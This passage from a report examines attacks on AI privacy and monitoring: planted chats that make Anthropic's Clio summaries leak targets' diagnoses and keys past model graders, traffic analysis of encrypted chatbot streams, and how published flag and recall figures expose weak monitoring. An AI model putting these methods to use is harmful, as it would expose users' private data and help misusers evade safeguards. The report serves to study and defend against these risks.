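| Qwen | 65 of 100 | 64 | 77 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| LLaMA | 20 of 100 | 20 | 23 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| Gemma | 19 of 100 | 19 | 37 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Claude | 17 of 100 | 17 | 26 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Every answer in the two right-hand columns was correct. Without the group descriptions, a model that guessed from age, sex and one symptom was right for only 22 of the 100 patients.

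The attack can work only if the first model keeps the disease in its description, which it often did. Claude's small model kept it in 49 of its 100 first-stage descriptions, and Qwen's kept it in 73. These figures can't be compared directly with the 1.5% from 2024 because the two tests counted different things. Anthropic's scale counts an illness as private information only if the text also helps to identify who has it.

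This difference also explains why the final check missed the leaks. In the undisguised attack with five known symptoms, 163 descriptions across the four model families gave away a patient's disease. The grading model flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score of 5. A newer Claude model did no better. The graders' stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that the ages and illnesses were generic.

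Their judgment was reasonable by Anthropic's scale. Many thousands of men are 34 and have epilepsy, so a stranger couldn't identify Tom from the description. But the attacker doesn't need to identify him, having chosen him in advance and built the group around him. A grader that sees only the description can't detect this.

The attack also worked outside medicine. In a second test, the attacker targeted 100 requests to build an app, each containing a secret access key, and recovered 56 of the keys with Claude running Clio. This test was easier for the attacker because each request included an instruction that the key appear exactly as written.

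The attack was much harder when there were more chats. With Claude running Clio and five symptoms known, the attacker named the disease for 26 of the 100 targets when there were 1,000 other chats, for 8 when there were 10,000, and for 2 when there were 100,000. Both answers at 100,000 were correct, but two cases are too few to show how reliable the attack would be at that size. A real sample could also contain several 34-year-old men with dizziness, and the attacker might then pull in a stranger's chat and attribute that person's illness to Tom.

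### Would the attack work on Anthropic's real data?

Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats possible, but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so outsiders would have to plant chats without knowing the study's question or dates. Enough of those chats would then have to be picked in random sampling, end up in the same group and get past both automated and human review.

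Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot meant the attacker could be an outside researcher, who knows the question in advance and could plant chats or tell a friend what to plant. Anthropic considered malicious researchers, but mainly the risk that they would design a harmful study, and it treated people who plant chats separately. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this leaves the difficulty of planting enough chats, possibly millions, as Clio's main protection. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report for the claim that malicious actors routinely send that many chats.

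A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic is right about large random samples. Suppose users had 100 million conversations with Claude during the sampling period and Anthropic picked 250,000 of them, or one in 400. To get 49 planted chats into the sample, the attacker would have to send about 20,000. That may be feasible, but however many they send, the sister's chat has only a one in 400 chance of being picked. If she had asked about Tom in 40 separate chats, the sample would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

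A higher minimum group size would help too. In notes on a video about Clio, the programmer Simon Willison recorded a goal of at least 1,000 users per group, compared with 50 chats in the experiment. The attacker would then need 999 accounts. The model that writes the description reads only about 50 answers per group, so it would read the sister's chat only 5% of the time. When Annamalai and colleagues planted 1,000 chats among 100,000, the planted chats landed in the same group as the target's in 9% of cases with Claude running Clio. If all these figures held for the real system, the chance of exposing one particular chat would be about 1 in 90,000.

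It is harder to judge whether human reviewers would catch the attack. The disguised version was designed to get past them, but the researchers measured the disguise by checking how often ages, sexes and symptoms still appeared in the descriptions, and didn't test it on professional reviewers. The copy of Clio used Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, for the first step, and Anthropic has said it plans to keep upgrading Clio, so the real system may resist the attack better.

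Anthropic could also answer the objection about outside researchers fairly easily by sampling chats from a period that ended before it first discussed the study with them, because nobody could then plant chats in the sample.

A regular report on misuse would have much less protection. If a company published descriptions every six months of all the chats it had flagged for weapons-related requests, everybody would know the subject and dates in advance. The company would have little reason to take a sample, so any flagged chat by the target would be included. Planted chats would have to look dangerous enough to be flagged, but the attacker would want that anyway. If each report covered 5,000 chats, the company could form at most five groups of 1,000, so it would be tempted to lower the minimum group size. And 5,000 is between the two smaller dataset sizes in the experiment, where the attacker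 exposed 26 and 8 of the 100 targets.

Before the August release, the privacy specialist Desfontaines wrote about the attack in *Research highlight* and criticised Anthropic for presenting Clio as safe by design without properly analysing possible attackers. Desfontaines added in a footnote that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason no longer applies to the pilot's descriptions, which anyone has been able to download since August.

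### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Urania, a Google research system that Liu and colleagues built, applies differential privacy to summaries of users' chats. It groups similar chats, adding noise when it chooses the centres of the groups. For each group, a model picks up to five words per chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each word occurs, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent words. Another model then writes the group's description from those words alone.

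In Urania, the model that writes the description never reads a chat, so planted instructions can't reach it. With one planted chat, an attacker can at most add a few words from the list and slightly shift the groups. Urania's guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote every other chat in the dataset, which is roughly the situation the *Cliopatra* attack tries to create.

Urania's privacy protection causes a large loss of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public dataset of chats and compared its summaries with those of a simplified, unprotected version of Clio. The next table shows the share of the unprotected version's topics that Urania still covered. Each ε value is the total for the grouping, the group sizes, the word counts and the word list.

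| Protection | Total ε | Topics still covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even at the protection setting that Liu and colleagues call high, a reader's odds of guessing correctly about one chat can rise by a factor of nearly 150. Stronger protection also reduced the number of groups of chats, from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping drops some kinds of conversation more than others, but couldn't tell which. If rare topics disappear first, as seems likely, a misuse report would lose more information than a report on ordinary use.

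Some of the surviving summaries are also vague or wrong. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the unprotected system filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because its list of words did not include "Russian". Models that compared the two kinds of summary nonetheless preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. This is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good, because when a model scored each kind separately from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4. Liu and colleagues think human readers might notice the loss of detail more than the models did.

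Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania with very weak protection. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attacker named were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. As with the census, a setting that guarantees almost no privacy in theory made a real attack much less reliable.

It did so partly by adding diseases that nobody in the group had mentioned. Neither an attacker nor an honest reader can trust such a description. If a group has no chats but passes the size test because of the noise, Urania fills its description with randomly chosen words from the list. In a misuse report, this could produce a false claim that users had asked about a weapon.

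Urania's guarantee covers only the published summaries, not the chats the company stores or the risks of sending them to another company's model for processing. The guarantee also protects single chats but not a user's whole history, and Liu and colleagues list protecting whole histories as an unsolved problem.

### Are the descriptions good evidence of misuse?

Even a description that exposes nobody can mislead readers about how much misuse there is. Anthropic warned its research partners that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Clio's instructions encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. For example, ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".

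The wording of a researcher's question can also make the summaries misleading. If the question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't offer "nothing" as an answer, Clio will report a problem in every one. Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from questions like this. Researchers can't easily catch the mistake because they never see the chats. In the pilot, Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

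Group sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same chats produce different groups. One run may split a kind of misuse across several groups, and the next may merge it with something else. A category could therefore double in size between two half-yearly reports even if users behaved the same. Clio also puts each conversation in only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics.

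Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and free-text descriptions to understand what each category contains. For misuse reports, fixed categories would also be safer. A company could use a system like Clio internally to find new kinds of misuse, have staff define a category for each in their own words, and publish only the counts. Because the report would contain only prewritten labels and numbers, an attacker couldn't get a diagnosis or an access key into it.

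According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI studies ordinary ChatGPT use in a similar way. It removes personal details, sorts chats into as many as 333 predefined labels for each of five questions, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. The researchers haven't attacked this system, but they say rare combinations of labels could still single people out. An attacker could also plant chats to bring a small group above the 100-user minimum, then subtract their own accounts from the total, as in a ban table.

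## What can someone watching encrypted traffic learn, and do published figures help them?

An internet provider, an employer or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can't read a person's chats with ChatGPT or Claude, because encryption scrambles the words between the user's device and the company. They can still see the size and timing of each piece of data, and using these to infer what the messages are about is called traffic analysis. Someone watching a connection often already knows who the user is, unlike a reader of a ban table, who has to work out which person was accused.

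### Why size and timing stay visible

A chatbot produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most services send the tokens as the model produces them, so that users can start reading at once. TLS, the standard encryption for websites, makes each piece unreadable but hardly changes its length:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

A watcher can use the same chatbot to learn how many bytes it adds to each token, then subtract them. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the web version of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, added a fixed 102 bytes to each token. DeepSeek splits the word "severability" into "sever" and "ability", so a watcher would see packets of 107 and 109 bytes and know that they held a five-letter token and a seven-letter one. Many pairs of tokens have those lengths, but a long answer produces a sequence of hundreds of lengths, and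 these sequences differ between topics.

Timing also reveals something about the text. Some services generate several tokens at once where the text is easy to predict, so those passages arrive in bursts.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how well a watcher could pick out one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a model write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on 80 of the phrasings, then tested how well the classifiers could recognise the other 20 from packet sizes and times alone.

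For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that averages its precision over all levels of recall. But nearly half of the recorded chats were about money laundering, and on a real network the share might be one in 10,000. At that rate, McDonald and Bar Or projected that for 17 models a watcher could catch 5% to 20% of the chats on the topic with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. For eight of these models, projected precision stayed at 100% even when the watcher caught half of the chats.

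The 100% precision figure is much less certain than it looks. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false positive rate could be as high as one in 3,900 (at 95% confidence). That would mean two or three false alarms for every chat on the topic, and because the watcher catches only a fifth of those chats, precision could be as low as 7%. Projected precision also falls sharply as recall rises. For OpenAI's o1-mini, it drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, a drop that one false alarm among about 2,300 harmless questions would produce. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading, and Microsoft adds that the amount and variety of the test data limit the projections.

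More training data improved the classifiers, so it would also help a real watcher. Seeing several matches from the same customer would help too, because they are stronger evidence than one. That evidence is weaker if the customer keeps asking about something harmless that produces similar traffic, such as the rules on tax evasion. The test compared questions about money laundering with randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show how often a classifier would confuse money laundering with closely related subjects.

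A correct match is also weak evidence of misuse. All 100 phrasings were questions about the law, and a law student is probably more likely to ask them than a money launderer. Microsoft was more worried about governments looking for people who ask about protests, banned material, elections or journalism, where merely asking about the topic can get someone into trouble.

### Padding, batching and fake packets

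McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Padding adds random text of random length to each piece of the response, so its size no longer reveals the token's length. Batching sends several tokens together (five in this test). Packet injection mixes in fake packets, which doubles or triples the traffic. Each defence lowered the classifier's average score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, from about 98% to between 93% and 95%.

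Even this small drop may matter a lot to a watcher looking for rare chats. In the main experiment, Microsoft's hosted version of GPT-4o mini had a score of about 93% without any of these defences. At that score, a watcher's projected precision was 100% when catching 5% of the chats on the topic, but only 2.3% when catching 10%. Microsoft's conclusion that its padding leaves no practical risk is therefore plausible, at least for the classifiers it tried. GPT-4o mini was also unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk.

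The researchers warned the model providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a field of random text called "obfuscation" to each piece of an answer, and Mistral uses a similar field called "p". Some providers declined to change anything and others never replied. McDonald and Bar Or recorded all their main results before the fixes, on models that are now at least a year and a half old, so their scores don't describe today's services.

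A fix by the company that runs the model doesn't necessarily protect people who use the model through another company's app. For example, when a start-up builds a medical chatbot on OpenAI's model, OpenAI sends the start-up several tokens at a time, but the start-up's website may pass them on to the patient one by one, without padding. Zhang, Wu and colleagues built such a chatbot on GPT-4o and tried to identify which of ten medical topics each conversation was about. They were right 92% of the time when they watched the chatbot's traffic, compared with 73% when they watched OpenAI's own connection. They surveyed seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chat websites that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves.

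NetEcho, an attack by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, goes further and tries to rebuild the whole conversation. It looks up known conversations with similar traffic, then has a language model write text that fits the observed lengths. The researchers report that it recovered an average of about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. Much of that would have been easy to guess. The medical questions followed a template, and the similar questions the attackers had already collected scored 0.94 out of 1 for closeness in meaning to the victim's question, which the full attack raised to 0.96 at most. The traffic contributed more in the legal test, where the questions had less in common.

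### Can a watcher recognise misuse or a refusal?

The most relevant test of this is *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026). It recorded 60,000 interactions with ten open models of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The benchmark used ten prompts in each of six categories, including adversarial requests, and sent each prompt to each model 100 times.

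For C6, which should be the category of adversarial requests, the classifier had a precision of 66.37% and a recall of 71.15%, using only the traffic from the model to the user. A random guess among the six categories would be right about 17% of the time. The results table labels the categories only C1 to C6, but adversarial requests come last in the list of categories, and the labels given in the text for code (C2) and mathematics (C3) match the order of that list.

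These figures come from a test in which one chat in six was adversarial. They imply that the classifier wrongly marked about 3,600 of the 50,000 other chats as adversarial, a false positive rate of 7.2%. If one chat in 10,000 were adversarial and the others resembled those in the test, the classifier would be right for about one in 1,000 of the chats it marked as adversarial. If one chat in 100 were adversarial, it would be right for about one in eleven.

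The task was also easier in the laboratory than it would be in practice. Every chat belonged to one of the six categories, whereas real users also ask for things like recipes and relationship advice. The classifier had information on which model had answered and where each interaction began and ended. The models ran on the researchers' own server. Ten prompts are also very few to represent everything a misuser might ask.

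Still, it would be risky to assume that the attack fails in real conditions. Researchers have had the same argument about Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit by routing their traffic through three volunteer-run computers. An earlier study with real Tor traffic found that the attack worked only on small sets of websites. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, changed how the attacker trains and got much better results. They made their own visits to the monitored pages and mixed them with real users' traffic. When 9% of visits were to monitored pages, their best classifier had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 92.2%. By the same calculation as before, its precision would be about 2% if one visit in 10,000 were to a monitored page. They also watched from the first of the three computers, where an attacker can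 separate pages that load at the same time, which is harder on café Wi-Fi. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with real chatbot users.

Refusals may be easier to recognise than topics because many are short. Song, Cao and colleagues detected some refusals in November 2026, though without looking at network traffic (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, 2026). In their scenario, an attacker rents one graphics processor in a server while someone else's chatbot runs on another. The attacker repeatedly reads from the server's shared memory, and the reads slow down while the chatbot is writing an answer. If the slowdown is short, the chatbot probably refused.

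With one very small model, this method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on refusals and on answers) of 95.5%, where 50% is chance. With a larger model from the same family, it reached 65% and 82% in two runs and failed in the third. It was unreliable on a Llama model and useless on a Mistral model, which refused only 2 of 22 prompts and answered the rest at full length. It could not even detect whether the chatbot was active on the one production-style system the researchers tried.

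Someone watching a network can also see when an answer starts and stops, and random padding doesn't hide that. If a filter always sends the same message when it blocks a request, blocked requests could be especially easy to spot, because without padding the message has the same length every time. But no published study appears to have detected refusals from network traffic, so this is a guess.

### How a published rate could help

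As with a company's own flags, how far a watcher can trust a match depends on how common the topic is. With *p* as the share of chats on the topic, and *r* and *f* as before (recall and false positive rate),

precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a watcher's classifier catches 20% of the chats on a topic and raises one false alarm per 10,000 harmless chats. In a million chats, the watcher would get these results:

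| Share of chats on the topic | Correct matches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 99 | 95% |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. According to *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018), if the false positive rate is higher than the share of visits that are on the topic, most matches are false, even at 100% recall.

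A watcher could use a published local rate to work out which row applies. OpenAI has already published a worldwide rate for one topic, reporting that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier performed as well on this topic as in the example, and 0.05% of the messages it checked contained such signs, half of its matches would be correct. Nobody has shown that a classifier can do this, but an insurer or an employer might act on a match with an even chance of being correct.

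A watcher who sees a lot of traffic could partly work out the rate without a published figure, because the number of matches per million chats rises from 120 in the top row to about 2,100 in the bottom row. However, 2,100 matches could also mean that the topic is rare and the classifier raises about twenty times as many false alarms as it did in the laboratory. A published rate would help the watcher tell these cases apart, so it would be most useful to someone who sees little traffic, like a school, or who has never tested the classifier on real users.

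Most safety figures are a poor substitute for the rate a watcher needs, because ban counts are only loosely related to how much misuse occurs. A local police force that treated a high ban count as a high rate of misuse would trust its matches too much. If the top row were correct, five out of six people it suspected would have asked about something else.

No study seems to have combined traffic analysis with published safety figures, so the claim that one helps the other is an inference from this arithmetic. The closest research is again about Tor. In *Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles*, Pulls and Dahlberg (2020) say that not knowing what share of visits go to monitored sites is one of the main obstacles for a watcher. They gave a simulated attacker a different kind of outside information: whether anybody on Tor had visited a particular site at a particular time, which advertising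 networks and the internet's address system can reveal. If nobody had visited the site, the attacker discarded the match. For sites ranked around 10,000th in popularity, this left about one false alarm per million visits. It helped much less with very popular sites, because somebody on Tor is nearly always visiting them.

A half-yearly ban table gives a watcher little of this kind of help, since it covers six months and millions of chats. A live counter would help far more. Suppose a small country has 100,000 chats a day, 10 of them about a certain weapon, and the watcher sees all the traffic. With the classifier from the table, the watcher gets about 2 correct matches and 10 false ones a day. Then suppose the company flags every such chat immediately and shows the country's total on a web page that updates every minute. The total rises in at most 10 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the watcher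 keeps only the matches from those minutes. Both correct matches remain, while a false one gets through only about once every two weeks. Precision rises from 17% to about 97%.

### Fixed dates and fixed formats

The Tor Project's *New low cost traffic analysis attacks and mitigations* advises people who run sensitive websites to record visit times only to the nearest minute, hour or day, depending on how many visitors they have. Publishers of safety figures can apply the same idea by reporting rarer events over longer periods.

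Releasing six months of events together works like batching, because readers can't tell when each event happened. This works only if the company sets the release date in advance. If it publishes an extra table a week after an arrest, or a correction as soon as it finds a missed account, readers can use the date to connect the figure to the event, even if the company has rounded it or added noise. The company can hold routine corrections until the next scheduled edition, though some incidents are too urgent to wait. Publishing only when there is something to report causes a similar problem. If OpenAI gives its number of police referrals only in some quarters, readers will wonder about the others.

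A fixed report format can hide whether there were any cases, much as padding hides the length of an encrypted message. Suppose a company adds a row for radiological weapons the first time it bans someone for asking about them, and withholds the number because it is small. Readers can still infer from the new row that there was a case. If the row had been there from the first edition, with the same "withheld" mark for zero as for any small number, they couldn't tell. The same applies to sections on particular countries and to notes that appear only when a cell needs explaining. A fixed format makes the report somewhat longer and duller, and readers have to wait for their figures.

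Other organisations don't have to follow the company's release schedule. A start-up can undo OpenAI's batching by passing on tokens one at a time. Police or courts can similarly reveal the timing that a half-yearly table hides by announcing cases as they happen, as the police in Brazil did. A company that shares case numbers with the authorities could ask them to follow its release dates, but it can't require them to.

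## When does a statistic show misusers where monitoring is weak?

People who misuse a chatbot can see when it refuses a request, but not when the request is silently flagged. A published refusal rate therefore mostly repeats what they could find out by asking, while a flag rate gives them information they would struggle to get any other way.

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) compared two ways of guarding a house. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees it happen will walk around the pit next time. A hidden camera can film a hundred intruders without any of them noticing, as long as the owner doesn't publish the pictures. A refusal is like the pit because the user sees it, while a silent flag is like the camera.

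Refusal figures do save misusers some trouble, because every test request gives the software another chance to flag them, while reading a table carries no risk. A company also reveals something about its monitoring whenever it acts on a flag. A banned user can guess that the company noticed something, though not which message it was. An AI company has no cover story for a ban like the one British intelligence used after decrypting a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Swire recounts that Britain made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, so that Germany wouldn't realise Britain could read its messages.

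### What a count of flags gives away

The number of flags is *N*[*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*], where *N* is the number of chats, *p* the misuse rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Suppose two companies each handle a million chats with a false positive rate of 0.05%. They can publish the same total even if one catches a much smaller share of misuse.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
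| Chats that are misuse | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Recall | 60% | 30% |
| Correct flags | 600 | 600 |
| False flags | about 500 | about 500 |
| Published total | about 1,100 | about 1,100 |

Company A misses 400 cases and Company B misses 1,400, but nobody can tell this from the totals. Now suppose that researchers publish an independent estimate that 0.2% of B's chats are misuse. Solving the formula for recall gives

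*r* = [flags/*N* − (1 − *p*)·*f*] / *p*

which is (0.0011 − 0.0005) / 0.002, or 30%. Two figures that were harmless separately have revealed the weakness.

A reader who doesn't know the false positive rate can calculate an upper limit on the share of cases B caught. Even if all 1,100 flags were correct, B would have caught only 55% of its 2,000 cases. If B also publishes how many flags its staff confirmed, the reader can calculate the share without the false positive rate, because 600 confirmed cases out of 2,000 is 30%.

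A company could estimate misuse itself by having staff read a random sample of chats. If 0.2% of chats involved misuse, a sample of 50,000 would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. An estimate that used the same classifier that flags chats would be much less useful, because it would miss the same cases and so understate misuse and overstate recall.

Misusers can also misread a change in the total. If OpenAI published its flag counts, a misuser who saw them drop after the switch to its more precise image classifier might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had relaxed its monitoring, and then get caught.

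Very detailed tables of flag counts carry another risk. If a cell is normally zero, someone can send a few test chats and see from the next edition whether the software flagged them, so the company has in effect published what its monitoring detects. This is much harder with a total of 1,100, because chance alone would typically move that number by about 33 in either direction.

### The figure that both sides want

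Recall for each type of misuse, meaning the share of attempts a company catches, is probably the best single figure for judging a safeguard. A parent would want to know it for grooming, and a regulator would want to know it for weapons. Misusers would also want this figure more than any other, so a company can't simply publish the useful numbers and withhold the dangerous ones.

It is unclear how much a misuser gains from a published figure for recall per chat, because the figure doesn't show how likely they are to escape notice over many chats. Suppose recall is 30% per chat. If the software had an independent 30% chance of catching each chat, a person who needed ten chats would escape notice only about 3% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because software that misses one chat will probably miss others like it. The real chance of escaping is therefore somewhere between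 3% and 70%. The public would learn more from recall per account, but so would misusers.

How the company divides its figures also matters. Someone who wants to build a weapon won't switch to fraud because the company catches less of it, but they might well switch to another language or another of the company's products. Misusers can therefore act on a table of recall by language, while a table by type of harm mostly shows them their odds of being caught. But people who speak a less common language have good reason to ask whether the safeguards work in it.

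Reporting broader categories hides where monitoring is weak. Suppose a company catches 70% of 800 fraud cases and 20% of 200 weapons cases. It catches 600 of the 1,000, so it can publish a combined recall of 60%. Even a reader who knows how many cases were in each category can't work out the weapons figure, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. But the combined figure also keeps the public from learning that the company missed 160 weapons cases, and it makes the company's weapons monitoring look better than it is.

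The company could instead publish each figure after it has closed the gap. Software firms often do something similar with security flaws, and Swire noted in 2001 that security professionals often had time to develop a patch before announcing the problem. This works less well for recall, because nobody can patch a classifier to catch everything, and a company could withhold an embarrassing figure for years by saying it was still working on the gap. If it delays only the weak categories, the missing rows also show misusers where to look. It would have to delay every category by the same period, perhaps a year, and then publish whether or not it had closed the gaps. By then it may have replaced the classifier, which would make the old figure less useful to misusers, but also to a parent choosing a chatbot.

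Giving full detail only to a regulator avoids most of these problems. Johnston's *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* describes a scoring tool, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for deciding how much of a weakness to disclose and in what forum. Johnston points out that defenders are unlikely to fix problems they don't know about. A regulator that sees a recall of 20% can press the company to improve it without telling anyone else. But the public then has to trust the regulator to understand the figures and act on them.

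These approaches can also be combined. The regulator could receive recall for each category and publicly confirm that the company catches at least half the cases in every category. Misusers would learn little from that, and parents would learn more than they do from an average. If recall in any category later fell below half, the regulator would have to withdraw the statement, but readers still wouldn't know which category had failed.

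### What Anthropic shared and withheld

In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, some of the AI-written descriptions of Claude conversations concerned people breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic shared the vast majority of these misuse descriptions, withholding only those that covered how users got around its safeguards "rather than what they attempted". It gave the researchers a brief reason each time it withheld or edited something.

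| Study | Groups removed or edited | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The percentages cover every removal and edit, including those for quality or privacy, so readers can't tell how many related to safeguards. Oxford's percentages also exclude the question that Anthropic dropped entirely. The affected groups were larger than average in all three studies, and more than twice the average size in Stanford's. A reader who saw only the share of groups would therefore underestimate how much material Anthropic held back or changed.

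The rule is sensible, and it makes roughly the same distinction as the choice between categories of harm and categories of use. Knowing that people try to forge invoices doesn't help a forger much. The distinction will sometimes be hard to make, since a description of what someone asked for may include how they asked. The rule also doesn't cover success rates. Saying that most users got what they wanted would reveal no method, but it would still show misusers where safeguards are weak.

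The pilot's group sizes are too unreliable to serve as the independent estimate of misuse that a reader would need to calculate recall, the share of misuse that monitoring catches. When Anthropic checked the original system in 2024, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group, an error many times larger than a misuse rate of 0.2%.

A good fixed category for a particular kind of misuse, which Anthropic recommends instead, would however give readers *p*. If Anthropic then published the number of flags for that kind of misuse in a transparency report, readers could combine that number with *p*. Before releasing research on misuse, a company therefore needs to compare it with its own safety statistics, even if a different team publishes them.

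### Does secrecy work as a defence?

Computer security experts often say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a good defence should still work when attackers know how it is built. Military planners tend to believe the opposite. Swire tried to reconcile the two views in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. He classifies disclosures by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders, and names the four resulting cases. The examples from AI are not his.

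| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a worldwide total of bans | Open source: refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the exact signals that trigger a flag | Information sharing: recall by type of misuse |

According to Swire's model, secrecy works best against a first attack and works badly when attackers can easily try again, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Refusals meet all three conditions, so a company gains little by keeping refusal rates secret. With silent flags, attackers can still try again and talk to each other, but they don't find out directly what the software detected. Swire had already concluded in his 2001 draft that the usual security argument for openness doesn't extend to surveillance.

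People on security mailing lists soon challenged the 2004 article. Aitel objected that attackers can run any program as often as they like. Swire answered that they can't if the program runs on someone else's system and they don't have continuous access to it (see Aitel's reply, *Re: Security & Obscurity*, 2004). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fall between these two cases. They run on the company's computers, and the company can close an account, but the user may open another. The monitoring therefore stays secret longer if the company is good at linking a user's accounts.

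Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised the model but thought Swire underestimated how hard it is to know what attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, for instance by assuming attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that what attackers learn is often hard to estimate, but replied that surveillance seemed the one clear case for keeping methods secret. The case is less clear for AI monitoring, because every ban, warning or police referral lets users infer something about what gets flagged, and the company doesn't see what they infer.

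Shostack also pointed out that it's hard to know how well information circulates underground. If misusers already share a weakness among themselves, withholding the recall figure mainly keeps the public from learning about it. Swire's interviews in 2001 suggested that such knowledge often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers follow instructions they don't understand. This is probably less true now that an AI agent can find and explain the instructions.

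The other factor in the model is how much a disclosure helps defenders, which depends on who they are. Swire concluded that disclosure is most useful when many outsiders need the information and there is no way to reach only the friendly ones. A company's own safety staff already have its recall figures and can act on them without publication. But start-ups that build on the company's AI model, schools that buy accounts, and parents also make safety decisions. A start-up that knew the company caught only 20% of one kind of misuse could add its own checks. The company could tell its business customers privately, but it can't tell millions of parents without telling everybody.

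A company may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to security. In the 2001 draft, Swire argued that firms with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have similar incentives. He treated security and competitive motives separately in a later article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes. Publishing a recall of 30% would help misusers, but it would also be bad publicity. A company that publishes 95% for one category and calls the next figure too dangerous to release gives readers reason to assume it is low. It would do better to decide which figures to publish before measuring them, and then keep to that decision.

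Most of this dispute concerns how much detail to give. David Byrden made this point in a message that Farber (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, forwarded to a mailing list. He objected that Swire's question seemed to assume disclosure of every detail, which supporters of openness don't ask for. A statistic discloses very little detail, since even a low recall figure doesn't explain why the software misses certain cases.

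### Secret reports and public totals at US banks

US banks have to monitor their customers in secret, while the government publishes figures about the results. The federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires a bank to report transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect, for instance, that the money comes from crime. The bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, normally within 30 days. Like a flag, the report records an unproven suspicion. The bank must not reveal that the report exists, even if a customer's lawyer subpoenas it, but it must give the supporting documents to police and bank regulators when they ask.

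The secrecy also covers cases where the bank filed nothing. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) gives the example of a lawsuit in which someone requests a bank's records on three companies, including its decisions about whether to report them. If the bank hands over the records for the two companies it didn't report and refuses for the third, it reveals that it reported the third. Similarly, if a table of bans shows zeros but withholds small counts, readers can tell that a withheld count isn't zero.

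Regulators issued a joint statement to clarify that banks can still talk to their customers. Banking Dive reports that a bank may discuss suspicious transactions and warn that it might close the account, as long as it doesn't disclose a report that it has filed or plans to file. An AI company could similarly explain a ban and hear an appeal without confirming whether it had contacted the police. This is better for an innocent user than silence, though it is hard to contest a report that nobody will confirm.

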